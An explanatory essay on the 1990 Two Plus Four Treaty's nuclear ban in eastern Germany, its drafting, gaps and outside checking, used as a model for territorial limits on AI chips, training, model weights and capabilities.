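# The nuclear-weapon-free zone in eastern Germany as a model for territorial limits on AI

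## What was the 1990 zone in eastern Germany, and why compare AI with it?

The Treaty on the Final Settlement with Respect to Germany settled the international aspects of German unification. The two German states signed it in Moscow on 12 September 1990 with France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, the four powers that had occupied Germany after the Second World War. It is therefore commonly called the Two Plus Four Treaty. Most of its text concerns borders, the size of the German army and the end of the four powers' special rights, but Article 5 also made the former East Germany and all of Berlin an area free of nuclear weapons. The historian Geiger (2022), in *Beginn einer neuen Ära*, describes this area as the only nuclear-weapon-free zone in Europe that is based on a treaty.

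A rule of this type is a territorial ban, which forbids something in a defined area but leaves it lawful elsewhere. Governments that worry about advanced artificial intelligence could write such rules too, for computer chips or for the models that run on them. It is harder to say whether they could tell if anyone was following the rules. The German zone offers some evidence on this question because it had no body to check compliance.

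### Germany in 1990

At the start of 1990 Germany was still two countries. The Federal Republic in the west belonged to NATO, the American-led alliance, and the German Democratic Republic in the east belonged to the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. Communist rule in the east had collapsed the previous autumn, and in March East Germans elected a parliament with a majority for unification. The Germans could not complete unification alone, because the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France still held legal rights over Berlin and over Germany as a whole, and the Soviet Union had an army in East Germany.

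On 1 October 1990 that army had 363,700 personnel in 17 divisions, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The European Context*, which made it the biggest Soviet force outside the Soviet Union. Press reports at the time rounded the figure to 370,000. The East Germans did not know the exact number. A speaker in the Volkskammer (1990), East Germany's parliament, put it at 360,000 to 380,000 and explained that the Soviet command had no duty to tell its hosts. On the western side, the US Army in Europe had 217,000 personnel.

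Both armies had nuclear weapons with them. In May 1990 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that tracked nuclear arsenals, counted about 4,125 American warheads in seven West European countries, with 63 per cent of them, or roughly 2,600, in West Germany (*U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Europe Factsheet*, 1990). They included artillery shells, short-range missile warheads and aircraft bombs. The United States held some for its own units and kept others in its custody for allied forces to use in a war.

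Much less is known for certain about the eastern side. Gunold (2021), in *Abzug unter Beobachtung*, a dissertation on the Soviet withdrawal, dates the clearest beginning of the nuclear deployment there to 1959, when Moscow moved medium-range nuclear missiles to a site about 100 kilometres north of Berlin, three years before it did the same in Cuba. It withdrew them within months. Shorter-range missiles, nuclear-capable aircraft and a network of depots for their warheads and bombs followed. The Soviet army kept custody of the warheads throughout, including any meant for East German launchers, and Gunold found the details of storage still unclear thirty years after unification.

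The East German leadership was hardly better informed. Moscow told it little about the nuclear weapons on its soil, Bange reports in *A Swan Song*. East German officers got a rare look inside Soviet missile sites when they escorted American inspectors sent under a separate 1987 Soviet-American treaty on intermediate-range missiles. So before the ban, East Germany could not have given a reliable account of the nuclear weapons on its territory. Any later promise about that territory depended first on the Soviet army leaving.

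### The bargain over NATO

The decisive talks took place in July 1990 between the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. The National Security Archive's *From the One-on-One Conversation of M.S. Gorbachev with H. Kohl*, a translated Soviet record of their meeting in Moscow on 15 July, shows that Kohl named three barriers to an agreement: the future of the Soviet troops, a united Germany's membership of NATO, and the size of its army. Gorbachev was ready to accept NATO membership if the alliance's troops stayed out of the east while Soviet soldiers remained. At that point he described this as a transitional matter that would become less urgent with time.

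Two days later, in *Results of the Kohl-Gorbachev Talks*, Kohl (1990) announced broader terms to the press in a ten-item list. United Germany would choose its alliance freely, and Soviet troops would leave within three to four years. Germany would cut its forces to 370,000 and would not produce or possess nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. One item placed a lasting restriction on the east. German units assigned to NATO could move in once the Soviet army had gone, but without launchers for nuclear weapons, and neither foreign troops nor nuclear weapons could be moved there.

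Money also mattered. The Roanoke Times reported that month that West Germany had pledged Moscow a $3 billion bank loan within a $15 billion aid package. Gorbachev told Kohl that some Soviet officers and journalists were accusing the leadership of "selling our Victory for deutschemarks". On the day of the signing, the Los Angeles Times' *Allies OK German Unity* presented the nuclear ban in the east as a concession the Soviets had won. Geiger counts the security promises, together with disarmament agreements, a reformed NATO and Western aid, as a central condition of Moscow's consent. This is good evidence that the package as a whole mattered, but it does not show how much the nuclear ban mattered on its own, or whether Moscow would have insisted on inspectors had the ban been its main aim.

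The result was a permanent ban without inspectors. It barred foreign forces, nuclear weapons and the systems that carry them from one part of one country.

The official English text of the *Treaty on the Final Settlement with respect to Germany* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1991) has ten articles, and none of them creates an inspectorate, meaning a standing body with the right to visit sites and report on compliance. The treaty sets out no checks on eastern Germany's nuclear-free status, although its drafters had a model for them. Under the 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors were visiting bases in East Germany and Soviet inspectors were visiting bases in West Germany. In November 1990, two months after the signing in Moscow, the same governments and the other members of both alliances signed a treaty with detailed checks on tanks and other conventional weapons. As Bange describes,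 it required them to report the location of their weapons and to admit inspectors.

### What there is to limit in AI

Most proposals for limiting large AI models start with the physical industry that the models depend on. An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations that train and run these models. Companies install the chips by the thousand in data centres, buildings with the electricity supply and cooling the chips need. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often measure a stock of them in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia.

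Training produces a model. Chips process a very large body of text or other data and adjust billions of numbers, step by step, until the model predicts that data well. The final numbers are the model weights. Inference means using the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. Both require computing power, or compute, and the total amount is usually measured in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation.

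A rough calculation gives the scale. At the precision that developers commonly use for training, an H100 can perform at best about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. Suppose that a company runs 10,000 of them for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, and gets 40 per cent of that peak speed in practice. The total is

10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 7.8 million × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

Training on this scale takes a building full of equipment and months of steady power, but the trained model is small. A model of one trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit network connection in a little over two hours. A single copy can run on a tiny fraction of the chips used to train it.

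*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two main dangers that might lead a government to limit AI. Advanced models could make weapons of mass destruction easier to develop, and people could lose control of the systems themselves. But a government that restrains its own developers may fall behind a rival that does not, so each has reason to wait for the other to act first.

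Some limits by country already exist. As Baker and colleagues noted in 2025, the United States controls exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries, and these controls affect harmless uses as well as the military ones they target. An export control resembles a territorial ban in that it depends on where the chips end up. But the supplier decides on an export control, and the receiving country has not agreed to anything. In the eastern German case, the host state, meaning the state whose territory the ban covers, accepted the limit itself and is accountable for it.

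### Four different bans

"No AI in this territory" could mean at least four things, and each would need its own kind of checking.

| Ban | What the host state would promise | What would stay lawful in the territory |
|---|---|---|
| Chip ban | No AI chips above an agreed number or performance | Using models that run on chips elsewhere |
| Training ban | No training of models above an agreed amount of compute | Owning chips, running finished models, training small ones |
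| Weights ban | No copies of the weights of specified models | Owning chips, using those same models over a network |
| Capability ban | No offering of specified capabilities, such as automated hacking, to people there | Owning chips, using models without those capabilities |

The chip ban is the most similar to the German rule because it covers physical objects that somebody has to ship, house and power. It would still need a threshold, because ordinary computers and phones can run small models and would otherwise be banned too.

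A training ban forbids an activity, and the chips that train a model can also run one. Finding a data centre in the territory would therefore not prove a violation by itself; an outsider would have to learn what the machines were doing. Article 5 covers a loosely similar case, weapon systems that can serve in either a conventional or a nuclear role. A ban on model weights would forbid a file, which can enter the territory without crossing a guarded border and be copied at almost no expense.

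The capability ban is the least like the 1990 zone. A company could break it by answering requests sent from the territory over the internet, without placing any chips, model weights or staff there.

These promises overlap only in part. A strict chip ban would also end large-scale training on the territory. It would do little about capabilities, since residents could still rent chips or use models abroad (remote access), so it would be the wrong choice for a government that wanted to keep a dangerous capability away from a population. A state could also honour a capability ban while hosting some of the largest data centres in the world.

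The German zone likewise kept nuclear weapons out of a territory but left their effects on it largely unrestricted. According to Kohl, NATO's mutual defence guarantee would cover all of united Germany from the first day, so American nuclear weapons based in the west or at sea could help protect the east. The ban was still enough for the Soviet government, which was concerned with what NATO might station closer to its borders. Whether AI's presence in a territory is also what matters depends on the danger in question.

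### What the comparison can test

Writers on AI agreements tend to treat verification, or checking whether parties do what they promised, as a precondition. Baker and colleagues argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI work unless they can confirm that others are doing the same. They propose six largely separate ways to check, from security features inside the chips to interviews with staff, but they expect the technical ones to remain open to evasion until much more research is done. If every AI agreement has to wait for that research, there may be none for some time.

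In eastern Germany, a superpower accepted a ban on the presence of nuclear weapons without any inspectorate. If the ban has held, some promises about territory can apparently work without inspectors, which raises the question of which AI promises are of that kind. The analogy does not seem to have been drawn before, and the evidence on each subject was collected without the other in mind.

A ban can be checked even without an inspectorate. States watch one another with spies and with national technical means, which are their own satellites and other remote sensors. Journalists and local residents notice things too. A ban may survive without inspectors because outsiders can see enough in other ways, because the host has little wish to cheat, or because cheating would gain it nothing. Each explanation would apply differently to AI.

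Several circumstances of 1990 may have made inspectors less necessary in the German zone than elsewhere. Only a handful of governments owned nuclear weapons, and they kept them under guard in special depots. Germany had renounced weapons of its own, so a violation would have required the help of a nuclear-armed ally. That ally could lawfully keep its warheads a few hundred kilometres to the west, so it had little military reason to move them. AI chips, by contrast, are commercial goods that private firms buy in large numbers, and the host state's own companies might want them badly. If this explanation is right, a ban on chips still has the best chance of working as the German zone does, at least for large installations, and a ban on weights or capabilities is much less likely to work that way.

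## What exactly does Article 5 forbid?

The last of Article 5's three paragraphs contains the permanent nuclear ban. The first two covered the years before the Soviet army's withdrawal, which Article 4 required by the end of 1994.

### Until the Soviet army left

During those years, paragraph 1 let united Germany station only territorial defence units in the east, outside the NATO structures to which its forces in the west belonged. Other states could not station forces there or carry out any other military activity. Read literally, this also excluded the Soviet army, but Article 4 allowed it to stay temporarily. *Two plus Four* (2019), a letter the British negotiator John Weston wrote soon after the signing, therefore takes the paragraph to cover only states other than Germany and the Soviet Union.

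A separate German-Soviet treaty of October 1990 regulated what the Soviet troops could do before they left. As the international lawyer Torsten Stein (1991) explains in *External Security and Military Aspects of German Unification*, it confined manoeuvres to the army's own training areas and prohibited field exercises with more than 13,000 soldiers. The Soviet command also had to give a month's notice of any exercise above regiment level. Article 5 contains no such figures or notice periods.

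Paragraph 2 made an exception for Berlin, where the United States, Britain and France had kept garrisons since 1945. The garrisons could stay as long as the Soviet army did, "upon German request" and under an agreement with the German government. They could not bring in new categories of weapons or have more troops or equipment than at the time of signature, but the treaty gives no figures for that date. The British government cared about the words "upon German request". Weston's West German counterpart had warned him that Moscow would try to remove them and so blur the difference between the Western garrisons and the remaining Soviet forces, but Moscow never tried.

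Neither paragraph mentions nuclear weapons, so on this wording Article 5 did not oblige the Soviet army to remove its warheads before its troops left. The nuclear ban took effect only once the withdrawal was complete.

### What the permanent ban covers

The first sentence of paragraph 3 allows German units assigned to NATO into the east after the Soviet withdrawal, "but without nuclear weapon carriers", meaning the missiles, aircraft and other systems that deliver nuclear weapons. The second makes an exception for certain weapons with more than one use. The third is a general ban on stationing or deploying "foreign armed forces and nuclear weapons or their carriers" in "that part of Germany".

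The ban covers the territory of "the present German Democratic Republic and of Berlin", which includes the former West Berlin. East Germany ceased to exist three weeks after the signing, but the ban still follows its old border. The negotiators did not need to draw a map because both sides had guarded that border for forty years.

The ban on foreign forces is the broadest of the three, since it applies whatever weapons they have. Stein judged that this part of the compromise served the wishes of the Soviet Union in particular, "if not solely". He thought neither Poland nor Czechoslovakia would have objected to American or British troops on its border with Germany.

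The treaty does not define "armed forces". *Die Aufstellung des Command Task Force Baltic* (2024), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages), takes the term to mean armed contingents large enough to matter for security policy. This reading became important in a later dispute over a naval headquarters in Rostock. Smaller questions arose immediately, such as whether an allied soldier could visit the east privately in uniform. Stein recommended civilian clothes to avoid provoking a Soviet protest.

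The second category, nuclear weapons, has no exceptions. In practice the rule concerns other states' weapons, because Article 3 confirms Germany's renunciation of its own. Stein points out that this renunciation did not rule out German aircraft or missiles delivering American warheads in a war, once the United States had released them. Article 5 barred both the foreign warheads and the German carriers from eastern Germany.

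The third category is carriers. The ban on them matters because they are easier to see than warheads and take longer to replace. Without this ban, NATO could have kept nuclear missile launchers in the east and stored the warheads a short drive away in the west.

The treaty's English, French, German and Russian texts are equally authentic, but differences between them allow two readings of this short ban. In the parallel texts printed in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu dem Vertrag vom 12. September 1990* (1990), the French word for "foreign" comes at the end of the list of what is banned, where it can describe the nuclear weapons and carriers as well as the forces. In the English and German texts, the word for "foreign" comes at the beginning and most naturally describes only the forces. The difference matters little, since Article 3 rules out German nuclear weapons and the first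 sentence of paragraph 3 deals with German carriers.

The drafters also did not specify who has to refrain, only what must not happen in eastern Germany. According to the Bundestag research paper *Loslösung vom Zwei-plus-Vier-Vertrag* (2026), the ban binds the former occupying powers as well as Germany, and it is the only treaty obligation those powers still have to perform. Belgium, Canada and the Netherlands also had troops in West Germany in 1990 but did not sign the treaty, so the ban reaches them only through Germany, which has to keep their forces out of the east.

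The eastern German zone is not demilitarised. Since the Soviet withdrawal, Article 5 has let Germany base as many of its own tanks and conventional aircraft there as it likes, within the ceiling on its forces as a whole. Paragraph 3 does not limit the numbers, structure or equipment of German troops in the territory, although East Germany's last prime minister, Lothar de Maizière, said at the signing that they would lack all three for an offensive. He also spoke of a "special military status" for the territory, according to the American minutes of the meeting, the National Security Archive's *September 12 Two-plus Four Ministerial in Moscow*, which record both remarks.

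### Aircraft and artillery with two roles

Many fighter aircraft and artillery pieces are dual-capable, meaning they can deliver either conventional or nuclear weapons. A ban on every carrier capable of delivering nuclear weapons would have prevented Germany from basing some of its ordinary equipment in the east.

The second sentence of paragraph 3 therefore exempts conventional weapon systems that may have other capabilities, provided that in the east they are "equipped for a conventional role and designated only for such". Both conditions must hold. An aircraft might need particular wiring or release gear to carry a nuclear bomb, and a technician with access could look for that equipment. Designation depends on orders, war plans and training, and an aircraft's orders don't change how it looks from outside.

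Both conditions also apply only "in that part of Germany". A squadron in western Germany can have a nuclear role, and an aircraft of the same model can serve at an eastern base if it has no nuclear equipment or nuclear task there. Under this wording, a single aircraft could even fill both roles at different times. The exception does not cover a system built purely for nuclear use, because it applies only to "conventional weapon systems".

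In English, the rule "does not apply" to these systems, whereas the German *Darunter fallen nicht* means that they do not count as nuclear weapon carriers at all. The German wording makes it easier to extend the exception to the general ban in the next sentence, which mentions carriers again. Without that link, the treaty would allow a German dual-capable aircraft in one sentence and might ban it in the next. The German reading is more sensible because it gives the exception practical effect.

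The negotiators settled this point more easily than might be expected. It was one of three main issues still open on 7 September, when senior officials of the six governments finished four days of work in East Berlin. By the afternoon of 11 September it was, in Weston's words, "safely in the bag". The dispute that nearly delayed the signing was about the movement of Western troops.

### One night in Moscow

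The officials called this problem "crossing the line". Everyone accepted that no foreign army would have bases in the east, but they had not agreed whether American, British or French troops could ever go there for a few days, for example to train with the German army, once the Soviet forces had left.

The Soviet negotiator, Yuli Kvitsinsky, had said that large manoeuvres worried him most. The three Western allies offered to ban only those. The West Germans preferred to rule out all "deployment" and explain the word orally, because they thought Kohl and Gorbachev had agreed to this in July. On the evening of 11 September, the West Germans kept their allies waiting for an hour while they talked privately with the Soviet delegation. They returned with a provisional deal in which the treaty would contain a plain ban, and the West German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, would read out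 a statement that the Soviet side would hear in silence.

Genscher's statement had four points:

- There would be no large-scale military manoeuvres.
- Smaller activities were not specifically excluded, but would not necessarily take place.
- Sovereign Germany would decide how the word "deployment" applied.
- In doing so it would act with reason and responsibility, and bear in mind everyone's security interests.

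The allies objected that NATO should not give up options permanently in a treaty with Moscow, and that the deal restricted German sovereignty more than Kohl had in July. The West Germans replied that peace had broken out in Europe and the worry was unrealistic. They also argued that *verlegt*, the German word for what Kohl had accepted, went well beyond a promise not to station troops. Weston complained that the word had been used to mean "stationing", "deployed" or "moved", depending on the day and the argument. He asked Kvitsinsky whether Soviet silence would at least mean that Moscow did not disagree with Genscher, but Kvitsinsky refused to confirm it.

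At about 10.30 that night the meeting broke up with at least five proposals under discussion.

| Proposal | Treaty text for the period after Soviet withdrawal | Explanation of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | No deployment | None |
| American, British and French | No deployment "with the aim of holding large-scale military manoeuvres" | None needed, as the limit is in the text |
| West German | No deployment | Genscher's oral statement, with no Soviet reply |
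| First American fallback | No deployment | A further sentence in the treaty, leaving decisions on military activities to Germany |
| Second American fallback | No deployment | A letter from Genscher to the Western foreign ministers or to NATO |

Around midnight, Soviet officials told each delegation that the next morning's session was cancelled and the time of signature was uncertain. Weston thought this was a bluff, because the Soviet government was under the most time pressure. Genscher was alarmed enough to visit the US Secretary of State, James Baker, at 1.15 in the morning. By breakfast the Americans and West Germans had new wording.

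They still had to decide where to put the agreed words. Baker expected to need something in writing to get the treaty through the US Senate. The first plan was for Genscher to use the words in answering a prearranged question at the press conference, then confirm them by letter. Shortly before the formal session, Baker proposed an agreed minute, a short text that all six ministers would sign and annex to the treaty. Somewhat to the others' surprise, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted.

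Weston was a participant and wrote partly to complain about German conduct, so his account of motives needs some caution. The American record supports him on the outcome, confirming that the ministers settled the remaining military questions in a closed session before the formal meeting began, by agreeing on a minute about the word "deployed".

### What the minute settled

Under the one-sentence minute, the German government decides "any questions with respect to the application of the word 'deployed'", and it must do so "in a reasonable and responsible way", taking into account the security interests of every party. The German version applies the same rule to the word *verlegt*. The minute carries formal weight because all six ministers signed it and the German bill to approve the treaty explicitly included it.

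The minute keeps the points in Genscher's statement about who decides and in what spirit, but drops both points about manoeuvres. The Soviet Union therefore received a broad written ban but no written promise about the large exercises Kvitsinsky had said he feared, and the Western allies got no written right to hold small ones.

According to Stein, Germany alone decides whether Article 5 allows a particular exercise, and it does not necessarily have to consult the other parties, let alone obtain their consent. He thinks Soviet interests might rule out large manoeuvres, while the interests of Germany's allies might call for small ones. Allied forces also need explicit German permission in advance for any official activity in the east, under an exchange of notes between Germany and its allies in September 1990.

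The argument in Moscow was about troops, but the word "deployed" applies to nuclear weapons too. If an allied aircraft carrying a nuclear bomb landed at an eastern airfield for one night, that would hardly be stationing, which implies a lasting presence. The German government would decide whether it was deployment, although it would struggle to show that a decision to allow the landing had taken Russian security interests into account. Article 5 has no separate rule on transit, overflight or port visits that might settle such cases.

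The minute gives Germany no special authority over the meaning of "stationed", "armed forces" or "carriers", or over whether an aircraft is truly "designated" for a conventional role. On those questions, Germany's reading has no higher legal standing than Russia's or America's. The 2024 parliamentary paper identifies no definition of stationing or deployment in the treaty and uses NATO's glossary as a guide. The definitions of deployment it quotes refer to moving or positioning forces, and none sets a minimum length of stay.

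### Clauses that are missing

The treaty has no inspectorate, and the full text that the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office published does not require Germany to declare what is at its eastern bases or to notify anyone of movements. It also provides for no joint commission to hear complaints, no court or arbitrator, and no penalty for a breach. The closest it comes to an institution is in the preamble, where the parties express readiness to consider new arrangements within the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, a forum of states from both blocs.

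The last three articles cover only ratification, entry into force, languages and the safekeeping of the original. The Soviet Union was the last to ratify, and the treaty entered into force on 15 March 1991 (Frowein, *The Reunification of Germany*, 1992). The treaty has no expiry date and no procedure for withdrawal or amendment.

General international law fills some of these gaps. The Bundestag paper of 2026 applied the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the standard rules on how treaties end, and found no practical way for one party to leave. All the parties could agree to end the treaty, but the paper considers this a remote possibility. A right to withdraw can sometimes follow from what the parties intended, but this treaty's title calls the settlement "final". A serious breach by one party could release others, though only under strict conditions. The paper also found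 no fundamental change of circumstances, which is open to argument because the Soviet Union has since dissolved. Its stronger point is that a state cannot use changed circumstances to escape a treaty that establishes a boundary. Article 1 fixes Germany's borders, including the one with Poland, so this rule also helps protect the nuclear ban in the same treaty.

Article 5 also has no clause on war. Stein had no doubt that the restrictions would lapse if Germany came under armed attack, either because the right of collective self-defence overrides them or because war ends treaties of this kind. He thought the same would apply in a crisis when an attack seemed "more or less imminent" and allied troops might move east as a signal. The first claim has support in the law of self-defence, but the second puts the ban at much greater risk, because governments often disagree about whether an attack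 is imminent and the treaty appoints nobody to decide.

### Drafting devices for other bans

Some of these choices could also work in bans on other things, including AI. The simplest is the fixed boundary. The drafters used a line that everyone already knew and tied it to a date, so later political changes could not move it. This removes one source of dispute with almost no effort, but it helps only if the banned thing has a definite location.

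The role test lets the host keep equipment that has both acceptable and unacceptable uses, but forbids one of those uses within the area. A ban on AI training would need a similar test, although finding the machines would not prove a violation. That weakness mattered less in 1990 because the parties also banned the warheads outright, so a dual-capable aircraft in the east would still have had no nuclear weapon nearby. Without a second ban of that kind, a territorial limit would depend much more on its role test.

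Six governments could sign on time without agreeing about military exercises because they left interpretation to the host state, Germany. This also let Germany judge its own conduct, restrained only by a duty to be reasonable. The other parties could accept that in 1990 partly because the disputed cases were short troop visits, which they would probably hear about and could protest. The same clause would be less useful to them if the host could allow something harmful without outsiders noticing.

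## How was the ban checked without inspectors, and has it held?

There is no credible public evidence that anyone has stationed nuclear weapons in eastern Germany since the last Russian troops left in August 1994. But nobody has had the right to inspect the area for them in that time. Governments and the public have relied on satellites, spies, journalists and several inspection systems designed for other weapons, most of which have since lapsed. These methods were good at finding units, aircraft and missiles, but they could all miss a warhead in a bunker, as the Soviet army had shown before it left.

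### The Soviet withdrawal

At the start of 1991 about 338,000 Soviet soldiers were still in Germany, along with about 208,000 relatives and civilian employees. They occupied 777 barracks in 276 places and had 47 airfields. The last troops left at the end of August 1994, four months before the treaty's deadline.

An army of that size could hardly stay behind in secret. It needed trains and ports to leave, and the Germans ran the railways. Gunold describes how the German armed forces set up a liaison command to deal with the departing troops. Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, intercepted the troops' signals and worked with the eastern German railway. Germany could therefore follow the withdrawal closely without inspectors.

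The warheads were much harder to track. Article 5 did not yet ban them, and the Soviet side had no duty to tell Germany about them. In August 1990 the West German defence ministry wanted nuclear-capable missiles and heavy artillery, with their ammunition, to leave in the first six months of the withdrawal. Later that month a Soviet general told German negotiators in Moscow that the withdrawal agreement needed no passage on nuclear weapons, because none were stationed in Germany. Soviet officers repeated the denial in October, and in December they said their forces had no radioactive material. The Soviet commander in Germany, Matvei Burlakov, told a press conference the same thing on 5 March 1991.

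Eight days later, a BND report listed twelve depots that might still contain nuclear warheads. The BND considered warheads very likely at three sites, likely at five and possible at four. Gunold suspects that an allied intelligence service supplied the key leads, because the BND had known little about the subject until then and could suddenly give precise coordinates.

The German army then sent officers to look. On 9 April 1991 two of them drove to Altengrabow, a training area east of Magdeburg where the BND suspected there was a nuclear depot. They were photographing an ammunition store a few hundred metres from the suspected depot when Soviet sentries opened fire, and they fled. Ten days later three officers went back, officially to check where the restricted area began. They carried two pairs of binoculars and a camera but no weapons. A sentry fired from 100 metres and hit one of them,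 a major, in the upper arm.

Gunold dates the removal of the warheads to June 1991. The Soviet side had to apply for transports with special security requirements, and the German-Soviet working group on transport held an extra session about them. Some doubts remained, and visits to former depots at Torgau and Zeithain followed.

An empty depot is good evidence that no warheads remain there, but Germany couldn't conclude from empty depots that every warhead had left the country without knowing how many there had been and where. There is still no exact figure, though Gunold estimates that there were 1,000 or more in at least 23 depots in 1989. The stronger reason for confidence that they all left is that the whole army had gone by 1994, including the specialist units that guarded and maintained the warheads.

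### What Western intelligence had missed

The Soviet army had hidden most of these depots from the West for years. In 1963 the CIA believed that there were two underground stores in East Germany. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for Britain and the United States, had mentioned two hidden stores and told his handlers that they should be "very simple" to find, but the CIA's analysts could not find them.

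One reason was that the Soviet army kept many of its warheads in converted German ammunition depots from the Second World War, run by units called "repair bases" as cover. American analysts had more success with two purpose-built bunker sites, which they identified around 1970. By 1972 they judged such sites by their permanent staff, heavy guard, style of construction and special vans for moving warheads. Aerial photographs of the time seldom showed people or particular vehicles, so the analysts also needed agents and observers on the ground.

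Deserters filled some of the gaps. A Soviet pilot who flew west in 1973 described nuclear storage at airfields, which allowed Western services to add five sites to their lists. The ground forces' converted depots stayed largely unknown until about 1979, when a deserter described the one at Torgau.

Satellites have improved greatly since then, but they still do not show what is inside a closed bunker. The Soviet case suggests that looking for warheads usually means looking for the people, vehicles and buildings around them. This works when an army stores its warheads in purpose-built sites, but much less well when the sites look ordinary.

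### Inspections meant for other weapons

Several arms control agreements gave foreign officers access to German bases, although none concerned Article 5. The strictest inspections were under the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* explains how a short-notice inspection worked. The inspecting side announced its arrival at least 16 hours ahead but named the site only after landing. The host then had an hour to stop missiles and launchers from leaving the site and nine hours to get the team there. Up to ten inspectors could spend a day searching any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned item. The German armed forces recorded 74 such inspections at 12 sites in Germany between 1989 and 1998.

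The inspectors never counted warheads. The two governments only had to remove the warheads before destroying a missile, and could keep them. The treaty also did not cover aircraft, artillery or shorter-range missiles, which made up most of the nuclear-capable equipment in Germany. The inspectors could visit only sites on an agreed list.

American inspectors had one tool that could have helped with a nuclear ban. They measured the radiation from Soviet missiles to distinguish a permitted type with one warhead from a banned type with three. So by 1990 such equipment could detect a warhead at close range, but nobody had a right to take it into a bunker in eastern Germany to check Article 5. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks Germany's civilian nuclear material but has no mandate to search for an ally's warheads.

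The November 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which covered tanks and other conventional weapons, was more useful for watching the German army. Its members also had to report their combat aircraft and attack helicopters, and Russian inspectors could visit bases in eastern Germany to check the reports. They could count the aircraft, including dual-capable ones, but had no right to examine war plans or search for nuclear warheads. The inspections therefore only partly helped with the ban on carriers, because inspectors could not establish whether a dual-capable aircraft had a purely conventional role.

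In 1990 European governments adopted the first Vienna Document, a political commitment without the force of a treaty. They agreed to exchange information about their forces each year, announce large exercises and accept some inspections. Under an earlier agreement, four West German officers had spent three days in East Germany in August 1988 inspecting Soviet and East German troops. Such visits can reveal a foreign brigade on exercise, but the exchanged information would not show a few nuclear bombs in a locked store.

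Under the Treaty on Open Skies, in force from 2002, members could fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and photograph it. The cameras could show details about 30 centimetres across, enough to identify the type of an aircraft on a runway or spot new construction around a bunker. The host country had advance notice of each flight, so it could move equipment indoors beforehand.

| Means of checking | What it could reveal | What it could miss | Position in late 2026 |
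|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and other national technical means | Bases, aircraft, launchers in the open, new bunkers | Anything under a roof | Still available; commercial satellite images have added to them |
| INF inspections | Certain land-based missiles and their launchers | Warheads, aircraft, artillery, sites not on the list | Ended in May 2001; the treaty itself ended in August 2019 |
| CFE inspections | Numbers and locations of heavy weapons and aircraft | Warheads, and the role planned for an aircraft | Russia suspended participation in 2007 and withdrew in November 2023; NATO members then suspended the treaty |
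| Vienna Document | Units, their equipment and large exercises | Warheads and small or brief movements | Still exists, but inspections between Russia and NATO members have stopped in practice |
| Open Skies flights | Aircraft, vehicles and construction | Anything under a roof | The United States left in November 2020 and Russia in December 2021 |
| German parliament and press | Building work, foreign units, long-term basing | Well-kept secrets and short visits | Still active |

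Russia has thus lost nearly all its formal access to bases in eastern Germany. It still has satellites, intelligence services and whatever Germans publish.

German members of parliament can question their government about nuclear weapons, but the government does not confirm where American ones are. Even so, Germans widely know that the United States keeps nuclear bombs at Büchel, an air base in western Germany where campaigners have protested at the gates for years. Secrecy has therefore not kept the public from learning about a lasting nuclear base.

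The public learns less about when bombs are moved. In 2007 an analyst at the Federation of American Scientists noticed that Ramstein, another base in western Germany, was missing from an American list of sites due for nuclear inspections, and concluded that the bombs there were gone. The United States had probably removed them a couple of years earlier without announcing it. If it could remove bombs from a well-known base without the public noticing, it could probably also have brought a few to another base unnoticed, at least for a time.

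### East Germany's undeclared missiles

The East German army had 24 SS-23 missiles while American inspectors were visiting Soviet bases in the country. Washington believed Moscow had destroyed this type of missile, which was mobile and could carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. The case is a good test of outside checking because satellites, inspectors and military observers were all active in East Germany at the time.

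The East German leader, Erich Honecker, announced in November 1983 that Soviet SS-12 and SS-23 missiles would come to his country in response to new American missiles in West Germany. By 1986 he was calling them "devil's stuff" and saying publicly that he wanted them gone, according to Wentker's *The German Democratic Republic, Gorbachev, and the INF Treaty*. Soviet crews started packing up before the INF Treaty took effect. East German television showed soldiers loading crated missiles for return to the Soviet Union, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Reportedly Begin Dismantling Nuclear Missiles at East German Base*.

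About two years before it signed the treaty in December 1987, Moscow quietly transferred 72 SS-23 missiles to its allies, 24 each to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997). It declared 239 others and destroyed them while American inspectors watched. If both figures are right, the declaration omitted 72 of 311 missiles, or 23 per cent.

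The inspectors followed their rules but missed the missiles. The treaty bound only the United States and the Soviet Union, and the agreed list of sites covered only those two countries' missiles, so it did not include a base belonging to the East German army.

Accounts differ on who found the missiles first. The Roanoke Times' *SOVIET-MADE ROCKETS MAY VIOLATE PACT* (1990) reported that an American military mission with the right to tour East Germany by car had photographed what looked like a battalion of SS-23s with East German markings. The Los Angeles Times' *E. Germany Admits It Has Missiles Banned by Treaty* (1990) credited a German newspaper, whose report prompted a satellite search that found a launcher and a transporter but no missiles.

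On 7 March 1990, East Germany's reformist government acknowledged the 24 missiles and said it had begun destroying the system in February. It described their warheads as non-nuclear. Ronald Lehman, the head of the American arms control agency, told senators the same day that "we didn't know they were there".

Moscow argued that it had transferred the missiles before signing the treaty and so had no duty to destroy or report them. The Los Angeles Times' *Czechoslovakia Confirms It May Possess Banned SS-23s* (1990) reported that American officials thought this explanation was probably accurate but accused Moscow of bad faith. During the negotiations, Soviet diplomats had insisted that West Germany give up its American-made Pershing missiles but had not mentioned the SS-23s. A Los Angeles Times (1990) opinion article called the Soviet claim about the transfer date "unprovable".

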